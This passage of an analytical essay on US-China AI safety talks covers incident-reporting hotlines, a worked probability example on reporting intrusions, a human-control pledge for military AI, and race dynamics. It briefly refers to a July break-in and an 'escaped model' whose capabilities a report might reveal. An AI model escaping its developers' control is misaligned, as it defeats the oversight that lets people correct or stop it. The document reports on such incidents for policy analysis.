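Suppose 90% of such intrusions are accidents. The government responsible reports 80% of the accidents and falsely reports 30% of its deliberate attacks as accidents. After a report, the chance that an intrusion was an accident rises from 90% to 96%. Without one, it falls to 72%. The victim therefore has slightly less reason to worry when it receives a report, but more reason to worry when it doesn't than if the channel didn't exist.

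A government may be silent only because nobody has noticed the accident. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI did not publicly accept responsibility until five days later. For a hotline between governments to work, developers would have to tell their own governments quickly. Governments would also have a reason to say as little as possible, because a useful report might reveal how capable the escaped model was.

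In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. Chinese officials involved in the negotiations said they had too little time in September to settle the details, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary predicted that the next round would cover how to classify risks, which incidents each side must report, how soon, and what should happen if a side fails to report one.

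Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese government, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement.

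TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major operation. For now the promise is little more than words, though it may be sincere, because neither leader would want a machine to start a war by mistake. Each will have to rely on the other's self-interest.

The US and Chinese governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it took place. Three days before it was due, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would be easier to check than a promise about military decisions, since outsiders can at least test models that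 are on sale.

An agreement to slow down seems much further away. Chinese officials have dismissed American calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". Bessent has warned that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, and Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. In the terms of the earlier race models, they are describing high enmity and a decisive race, the conditions under which learning that a rival is close behind is most dangerous.

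The Chinese economist Cui Fan told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan. China might be more willing to discuss limits on AI if it got some relief from chip controls in return, but that relief would also help it catch up.

Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gives each government a way to punish a broken promise without going to war. The United States could tighten its chip controls, and China could restrict its exports of critical minerals. But either government might do the same over an unrelated trade dispute, and the AI dialogue could then collapse even if both sides had kept their promises in it.
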